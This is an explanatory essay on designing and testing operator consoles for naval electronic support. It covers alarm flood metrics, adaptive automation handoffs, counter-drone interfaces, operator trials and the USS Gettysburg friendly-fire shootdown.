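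IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives these figures for one operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time in alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when the operator gets more alarms than they can manage, for example over ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

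Many plants have been far from these targets. The Energy Institute gives industry averages of 900 to 2,000 alarms a day, with peaks of 180 to 350 in ten minutes, compared with a recommended 144 a day. It warns that operators facing as few as ten alarms a minute will quickly stop using the alarm list in an emergency. At the Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms, which came at 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident.

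The refinery figures don't carry over well to electronic support. The busiest scene Dyess simulated had eight new emitters a minute, or 80 in ten minutes, which would count as a severe alarm flood in a refinery. But the refinery target of one alarm in ten minutes assumes the operator needs about that long to assess the problem, correct it and see the plant recover. An operator who needs 15 seconds to judge a symbol can handle more. If operators may miss a 60-second deadline 5% of the time, the queueing model allows one alert a minute, ten times the refinery target.

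The IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to recalibrate the figures. The guidance behind them has also changed. IEC, the international electrical standards body, published a new edition in 2022, and EEMUA, an association of engineering equipment users, published a new edition of *Alarm Systems* in 2024. Other industries can still adopt the practice of measuring the average, the peak and the time spent in alarm flood separately, since a good average can hide a bad peak.

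### Automation that adjusts to the operator

Permanently transferring tasks to the machine would relieve the operator in the strait but leave even less to do in the quiet hours. Adaptive automation is meant to avoid this by changing the division of work during operation. *What to Automate* (Taylor and colleagues, 2013) describes a version in which the system does less in routine periods, so the operator keeps control, and more when the operator needs help. The system has to monitor the operator or the situation, estimate whether the operator is overloaded, and reassign tasks accordingly.

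The number of tasks waiting is the simplest sign of overload to measure, but the same number may overload a novice and not an expert. Late or wrong answers better reflect the individual operator's limits, though they appear only after the overload has done some harm. Brain activity, heart rate and eye movements might give an earlier warning, but they are noisy and vary greatly between people.

Estimates of an operator's state can be wrong quite often. Cummings and colleagues cite a system that used 43 physiological features to classify operators' states with just over 85% accuracy. At one estimate per minute, it would be wrong almost nine times an hour.

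Even if the software estimates workload perfectly, it can keep passing work back and forth. Suppose it takes over a third of the alerts whenever the operator is busy more than 80% of the time, and returns them when the figure falls below 80%. An operator who is 90% busy gets help and drops to 60%. The software then returns the alerts, the operator goes back to 90%, and the cycle repeats.

Two thresholds can prevent this. If the software returns the alerts only when the operator, with help, is less than 50% busy, the operator will be less than 75% busy without it. That is below the 80% that would trigger another takeover. Taylor and colleagues also suggest a slight delay before each switch, to make sure the change in workload will last. But if alerts arrive at six a minute, each minute of delay adds about two to the queue.

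O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves task performance, while its effects on situation awareness and workload are mixed. However, several of the studies compared adaptive automation only with manual work, so any benefit they found could have come from the automation itself, whether or not it adapted.

In a 2003 experiment by Sebok and colleagues, students did a tracking task and got help when their brain activity indicated high workload. Other students got help at the same times, regardless of their own workload. The first group tracked better and reported less workload, so the timing of the help seems to have mattered.

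In a 2011 study, however, switching tasks back and forth between operators and automation hurt performance when the operators were already very busy, which is when adaptive automation is supposed to help. In simulated air traffic control, adaptive automation worked better for gathering information and carrying out actions than for analysis and decisions. That is a concern for electronic support, where analysis makes up much of the work. Most participants in the reviewed studies were students using simplified simulators, so the results may not hold for trained crews.

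Researchers also know little about how long each division of work should last. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function* (2013), pilots tracked worse overall when the cycles of automation were longer, but cycle length made no difference in the 15 seconds after each automated episode.

### When the switch itself is a surprise

When the software starts a task transfer, it changes the mode without the operator's command. In a study of robot-arm control that O'Hara and Higgins review, participants preferred to make the changes themselves, partly because automatic ones were sometimes unexpected and confused them. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested assistance that adapted to the emotional state of people controlling a two-armed robot. The assistance reduced their frustration, but the paper warns that people who don't know that control has shifted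 may work against the machine until they adapt.

In electronic support, returning a task can be more dangerous than taking it. Suppose the software can take over the judging of minor alerts:

| Event | Who judges minor alerts | Who the operator thinks judges them |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet watch | Operator | Operator |
| Alerts increase and the software takes over | Software | Operator |
| Operator notices the change | Software | Software |
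| Alerts decrease and the software returns the task | Operator | Software |

In the second row, the mistake probably does little harm, since the operator may only repeat some of the software's work. In the last row, nobody is judging the minor alerts, and the operator would take the lack of results to mean there was nothing to report.

A safer rule is for the software to keep a task until the operator accepts it back. The console should always show who is responsible for each task. Making every switch voluntary would go further, and voluntary handoffs improved aviators' understanding in the US Army study by Vogl and colleagues. But in one experiment that O'Hara and Higgins review, switches commanded by the operator improved performance and confidence but added to workload. A reasonable compromise is to let the software take over under rules that the operator approved before the watch, and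 to require acceptance only when it returns the work. The console would need to remind operators about tasks they had not taken back, or they would still have too little to do during quiet hours.

Switches that follow visible events are easier to predict than those that follow an estimate of the operator's state, but they can still be clumsy. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a system that can run normal operations automatically, but it reverts to manual after an emergency shutdown or another abnormal event. This keeps the automation within the conditions it was designed for, but gives operators more to do at a very busy time. NuScale planned a switch in the opposite direction. When a reactor shut down, its alarms would automatically go silent so that operators could concentrate on the important ones.

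### The same problem in counter-drone systems

Operators who protect airports and military bases from small drones already face many of these problems. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) draws on trials of systems from several manufacturers. In the most dangerous cases, operators may have only a few tens of seconds to detect a drone, classify it, alert others and respond, while birds and ordinary aircraft clutter the screen. If the deadline is 30 seconds and each judgement takes 15 seconds on average, the queueing model predicts that 61% of answers will be late at three alerts a minute, and 22% even at one a minute.

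Their recommendations include several of the remedies above. The interface should group alerts by track, suppress rapid repeats, and make severe, certain alerts more prominent. When many tracks appear at once, it should cluster the unimportant ones and keep the labels of the main threats steady. Operators can also enter a "focus mode" that temporarily filters the scene to the most important track, and replay the last 15 to 30 seconds to see what they missed.

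These features seem sensible, but the paper doesn't name the tested systems or give figures for how much each feature helped. Some could also hide an important change. If the software suppresses repeated alerts about a track, it should still alert the operator when the track's identity changes, and focus mode should still let a new severe alert through.

Counter-drone operators have an advantage over electronic support operators because they can quickly check a track with a camera. Doroftei and colleagues recommend that selecting a track should immediately point a camera at it, which saves time and provides a view that doesn't depend on the radar. An electronic support console could send a bearing to a lookout or another ship with one action, but the answer would take longer to arrive. If it takes 40 seconds, a 60-second deadline leaves only 20 seconds for the alert to wait in the queue and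 for the operator to judge it. The console may therefore have to send the request as soon as the alert appears, before the operator has looked at it.

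## Testing with operators and reviewing failures in service

A console that sends a lookout a query about every new alert before the operator has seen it might save 40 seconds, or it might overload the lookout with requests. Designers can't determine this by analysis alone, so they eventually have to test the console with operators and see whether the operators can predict what it does.

### A trial the design could fail

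Designers learn little from a trial if they would count every possible result as a success. When testing the small mark for symbols that have a close second match, they can write down beforehand that the mark has failed if operators who have it accept as many wrong names as operators with the old display, or reject so many right names that they do worse overall. If designers wait until they see the results to decide what counts as success, they will probably find something that qualifies. In a trial with 12 unrelated measures, a design that makes no difference has a 46% chance of showing a significant difference on at least one of them at the usual 5% level.

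Testers also need scenes whose true contents they know. They can feed recorded or synthetic pulses into the receiver, so that the real software sorts them and makes its own mistakes, or script a mistake so that every operator meets the same one. The scenes should include any mismatches that designers found by comparing the machine with the operator's model of it, a crowded scene that the software sorts badly, and a radar that the system misses altogether. Some sessions should contain no failure, or operators will learn to expect one every time.

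At least one failure should come when operators have no reason to expect it. In the trust experiments by Guo and Yang and by Ranes and colleagues, the automation was wrong 10% to 30% of the time, so people had good reason to watch for errors. A fielded system might go weeks without an error that anyone notices. To imitate this, testers can give each operator several sessions in which the automation is right, then introduce one wrong name or missing radar without warning. Operators can consent in advance to unannounced failures. They will still know that someone is observing them, so they'll probably catch more errors than they would on an ordinary night watch.

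Testers can observe each operator's response to a first failure only once, because the operator will be looking for later failures in the same trial. Those later failures still help to measure how trust recovers.

### Recording what operators do

A trust questionnaire can miss differences in how carefully operators check the software. In a hypothetical trial, two operators both rate their trust in the software at 4 out of 5. The software marks 20 symbols as doubtful, and seven of them have the wrong name. One operator opens the details for 18 of the marked symbols and catches six errors, while the other opens the details for three and catches one.

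The log also shows that both operators found an error in one of every three symbols they opened, about the rate they would get by opening marked symbols at random. The first operator was more diligent but no better at choosing what to check. To get operators to check more selectively, the designers need to give them a better clue than the mark.

For each symbol, testers should record the correct answer, what the console showed, and whether and when the operator accepted the name, opened the detail, asked someone else or switched the function off. Testers still can't be sure of the operator's reasons from this record alone. Replaying the session with the operator straight afterwards can help, though people tend to give tidier reasons in hindsight.

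### Pausing the scenario to ask

To learn what operators predict, which a log doesn't show, testers can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, developed by the engineer Mica Endsley. They freeze the simulation at a moment the operator can't anticipate, blank the screens, and ask a few questions before resuming. They compare the answers with the simulator's record.

To test whether operators can predict the automation, the questions should cover what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. For the symbol that changed from a fishing boat's radar to a warship's, they might look like this:

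| Question | Correct answer | A telling wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What has the software done to this symbol? | Combined two groups of pulses and renamed the result | Found a new ship |
| Why did the name change? | The combined pulses fit the warship entry best | The ship switched on another radar |
| What will the software do next? | Compare again in two minutes, and perhaps change the name back | Keep this name until the operator changes it |

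An operator who missed the renaming lacked information, while one who saw it but expected the new name to stay had a wrong mental model.

Testers should allow for guessing. With four choices per question, an operator who knows nothing will get about 25% right. If 40% of operators answer a question correctly, and those who don't know the answer guess at random, only about 20% knew it: $(0.40-0.25)/0.75 = 0.20$. Asking operators how sure they are also helps, because those who are wrong are probably less likely to check before acting if they feel certain.

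One weakness of the method is that blanking the screen turns the questions into a memory test. Endsley found that people could still report what they knew five or six minutes into a pause. But an operator who can't recall a bearing may know where to look for it, which is often good enough. A variant by Francis Durso and colleagues leaves the display on and times the answer, so a quick, correct answer means the operator either knew it or could find it fast. But answering questions during a live scenario adds to the operator's workload.

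Questions also teach the operator what to look for, so once testers have asked why a symbol changed its name, the operator will watch for name changes. Testers should therefore vary the questions and avoid pausing the session with the unexpected failure, at least until the operator has had a fair chance to notice it. Pauses also give operators time to reason, so they may work out an answer that would not have occurred to them with six alerts waiting.

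Good answers don't guarantee good performance either. The operator on the USS Stark could have explained his alarm switch perfectly well.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose operators go through 60 trials of the new console and the automation never surprises them. If the true chance of a surprise is $p$ per trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{60}$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes a clean result only 5% likely:

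$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

So 60 clean trials are still compatible with a surprise in about one trial in 20. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

which means 299 trials without a single surprise. A handy approximation for the upper limit after $n$ clean trials is $3/n$.

If one surprise occurs in 60 trials, the upper limit on the surprise rate rises to 7.7%, and showing that the rate is below 1% then takes 473 trials. A console with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a surprise, so failing that test doesn't prove that the rate is above 1%.

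Assuming that trials are independent usually overstates the evidence. If six operators do ten trials each, one operator with a wrong mental model may be surprised repeatedly while the others never are. Statisticians measure how similar each person's results are with a correlation $\rho$, and divide the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per person. With $\rho = 0.2$ (an invented value), the 60 trials are equivalent to only about 21 independent ones, and the upper limit on the rate of surprises, if none occurred, is roughly 13%.

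Unexpected first failures are harder to test, because each test needs a new operator. Few navies could spare 299 operators to test one kind of failure, so first-failure sessions are better for finding common faults than for proving that a fault is rare. If a failure would fool one operator in five, a group of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one who is fooled. If it would fool one in 20, the chance falls to 64%.

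Designers also have to convert a rate per trial into a rate per watch. If each trial represents one event and a busy watch contains 50 such events, a 1% surprise rate gives the operator about a 40% chance of at least one surprise.

### Why crews get little realistic practice

Exercises could supply many more trials and would let operators experience their first surprises before a war. But anyone within range can record an exercise. A ship that reacts to a training signal reveals something about which signals its software recognises and how fast it responds, and a transmitter that imitates a foreign radar reveals how much its owner knows about that radar. Armed forces therefore have good reason to hide some of their equipment's behaviour, even when their own crews are training. Strong transmissions can also interfere with civil users of the spectrum.

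Electronic support should be easier to practise than jamming because listening alone reveals nothing to others. Instructors can inject synthetic pulses straight into the receiver while the ship is in harbour, without anyone outside detecting them. But a simulator contains only what its designers thought to include. If its signals are cleaner than real ones, the software will sort them more accurately than it would at sea, and the crew will learn to trust its symbols too much.

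Real recordings contain clutter, but nobody knows everything in them. A reasonable compromise is to add a few synthetic radars to a real recording. Testers can then check whether the system found and correctly named those radars, but not whether everything else on the screen was right.

### What the rules ask of the interface

Designers can't get a target for surprises from the main published rules, but some do ask for predictability:

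| Rule | What it asks of the interface | Does it cover an electronic support console? |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023 | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Not by itself, because the directive concerns weapon systems |
| CS 25.1302, the European certification rule for large aeroplanes' cockpit equipment | Behaviour that matters to the crew is predictable and unambiguous, and the crew can intervene and manage their errors | No, but it is a useful model |
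| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Users can interpret the output, and overseers can understand its limits, guard against over-reliance, override it and stop it | No, if the system is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

The cockpit rule comes closest to what an electronic support operator needs. It covers how the equipment behaves as well as what it displays, so a manufacturer can't satisfy it just by adding a status page. It is also based on the assumption that competent crews acting in good faith will make mistakes, and that designers should help them recover. The autopilot logic that surprised the MD-88 captain would be hard to justify under this rule.

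Directive 3000.09 also requires testing to show that weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This may be harder to meet than the interface requirements because crews get so little realistic practice. The phrase "readily understandable" needs a test before it means much. A programme could require that trained operators correctly predict the system's next action in a stated share of test pauses.

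The AI Act's military exclusion depends on how a system is used, so a company that sells its military signal classifier to a coastguard or a telecoms regulator may not be able to rely on the exclusion for that sale. Even then, Articles 13 and 14 apply only if the system counts as high-risk. Those obligations were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Because dates and texts can change, a design team should record which edition of each rule it tested against.

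### The USS Gettysburg

Some failures happen despite both trials and rules. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet that was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser also fired at a second jet and narrowly missed. Its crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. Both aviators in the lost jet ejected and survived.

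The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. The cruiser's task was air defence, which relies on radar and identification systems more than on electronic support, but its crew also worked from symbols on screens. Military Times and WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025) give most of the sequence, here apparently in UTC, three hours behind local time:

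| Time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | Aircraft launch for strikes on Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and some strike jets switch to defending the ships |
| 11:25 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires at the first jet |
| 92 seconds later | It fires at the second |
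| The next few minutes | It targets a third jet, and someone aboard shouts "abort" before it fires |

The call "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit. The strike group's battle watch captain, who had the power to overrule the cruiser, did not order it to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) and Link 16 should both have marked the jets as friendly. IFF had also failed to identify the Tornado to a Patriot crew. In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, watchstanders describe frequent, intermittent IFF faults. The ship's equipment showed stale replies, failed to show encrypted ones, and did not match replies with the network that pools radar data between ships. Investigators found that Link 16, over which each aircraft reports its own position and identity, had been noticeably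 degraded for weeks. The three-hour outage had ended by the time of the shooting, which may have made the link look more reliable than it was.

The radar picture was also poor. TWZ reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. An early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch then changed while the jets were on their way back, and the new operators didn't know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Military Times adds that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. If they had been right, and if IFF had been working, an unknown contact heading for the carrier would have been very suspicious.

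An "unknown" label could mean that an aircraft had not replied, or that it had replied but the cruiser's equipment had failed to show the reply. The operators had no reason to consider the second possibility. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, goes further in a commentary that relies on unnamed sources. Station HYPO reposted it as *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in February 2025, months before the Navy released its findings. Eyer writes that an operator did get a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, and that the crew misidentified the jet when the radar picked it up again. If so, the identification may have disappeared with the old track, much as a watch on a symbol can disappear when software merges two records.

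Eyer also writes that another operator identified the jet from its radar emissions, which is the job of electronic support. The operator apparently pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the ship's computers. This would be an especially bad automation surprise, because the operator would have thought the warning had arrived. Eyer says three kinds of message got stuck, and investigators did find problems with two of them, the IFF replies and the Link 16 position reports. Press accounts of the investigation don't mention the third kind, the electronic-warfare messages, so that part of his account remains unconfirmed.

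### Equipment, training and command

The Navy put more weight on people. In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little integrated training and a lack of both cohesion across the strike group and "forceful backup", which means speaking up about a mistake until someone acts on it. Its summary of this incident does not mention the faulty equipment.

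This emphasis has good support. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and it took no part in planning the strikes. The air wing's air-defence briefing did not reach every unit involved. Some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours. On the night of the shooting, people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. The investigation held the cruiser's captain responsible and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

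But the Navy's repairs show that equipment mattered too. Officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just the Gettysburg. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system, and has started 15 training initiatives.

More than 30 Navy ships took part in the fighting, but the accounts of the investigation describe no other shooting like this one. The IFF fault was therefore probably not enough by itself to cause one, though it may still have mattered. Eyer writes that the missile system will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid encrypted reply. If he is right, a working IFF system would probably have stopped even a tired and badly coordinated crew. That safeguard and the label on the screen failed together because both depended on the same replies.

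Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on technology. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* describes this as over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's information, and *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor in Series of Costly* (2025) notes that the technology had already had problems. The criticism is fair to anyone who knew about the faults and ignored them, but less fair to the operators who had just come on watch, because nobody had told them that IFF was less reliable than they assumed. Telling such operators to trust the system less would be a poor remedy, because they would then doubt it just as much when it was working.

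### What the four properties would have changed

Transparency is the property most likely to have helped. The display could have shown the condition of IFF next to each unknown contact, for example "no reply, IFF unreliable since 21:40" (an invented time). Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft for every missile, and missiles never reply. If IFF shows a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft, a contact with no reply has a 91% chance of being a missile. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, the chance is only 17%. Without the IFF condition, the operator sees the same symbol in both cases, although firing is reasonable only in the first.

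The console can show this only if something detects the fault. Intermittent faults are hard to catch with a self-test, so it might be better to keep querying aircraft that the crew has already identified from another source. If IFF loses 30% of replies at random, there is only a 3% chance that ten known friendly aircraft will all answer normally. The next watch would also see a warning based on this check, even if nobody remembered to pass it on.

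The fault was so misleading partly because it was intermittent. Operators expected IFF to mark every friendly aircraft, and it worked often enough that they kept expecting this. The best remedy was to fix the software, as the Navy has since worked to do. Until then, the system could have used separate labels for "queried, no reply" and "could not query reliably", so that operators did not have to treat both as "unknown".

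Designing for criticality would have meant requiring the Gettysburg to check with the carrier by voice before engaging whenever IFF or Link 16 was degraded. The Houthis had fired real cruise missiles at the group that night, and a 30-second check could be fatal if a missile is close. The finding that there was enough time suggests the delay would have been acceptable here, but it might not be in a heavier attack.

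The benefit of attention to pace is less clear. The watch changed while aircraft were landing, when a new operator most needed to know which contacts were friendly. The console could have required the incoming operator to confirm a short list of current faults, or the ship could have delayed the change until the jets had landed. The 92 seconds between the shots also gave the crew some time to find out what the first missile had hit. But a forced wait after every shot would be dangerous when several missiles really are on the way.

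None of this would have given the Gettysburg more days of training with the carrier or made anyone speak more forcefully on the radio. But a clear warning about IFF would have given a hesitant watchstander definite evidence to cite. Designers could test this by running the same scenario with and without the warning, using crews who don't know that IFF will fail.

American aircraft have since been lost in similar circumstances. Three F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March 2026. Associated Press' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, while Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles. An F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to a preliminary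 finding reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz confirmed as*. The full investigation is still under way, and neither the preliminary finding nor the reports on Kuwait establish what part automation played.
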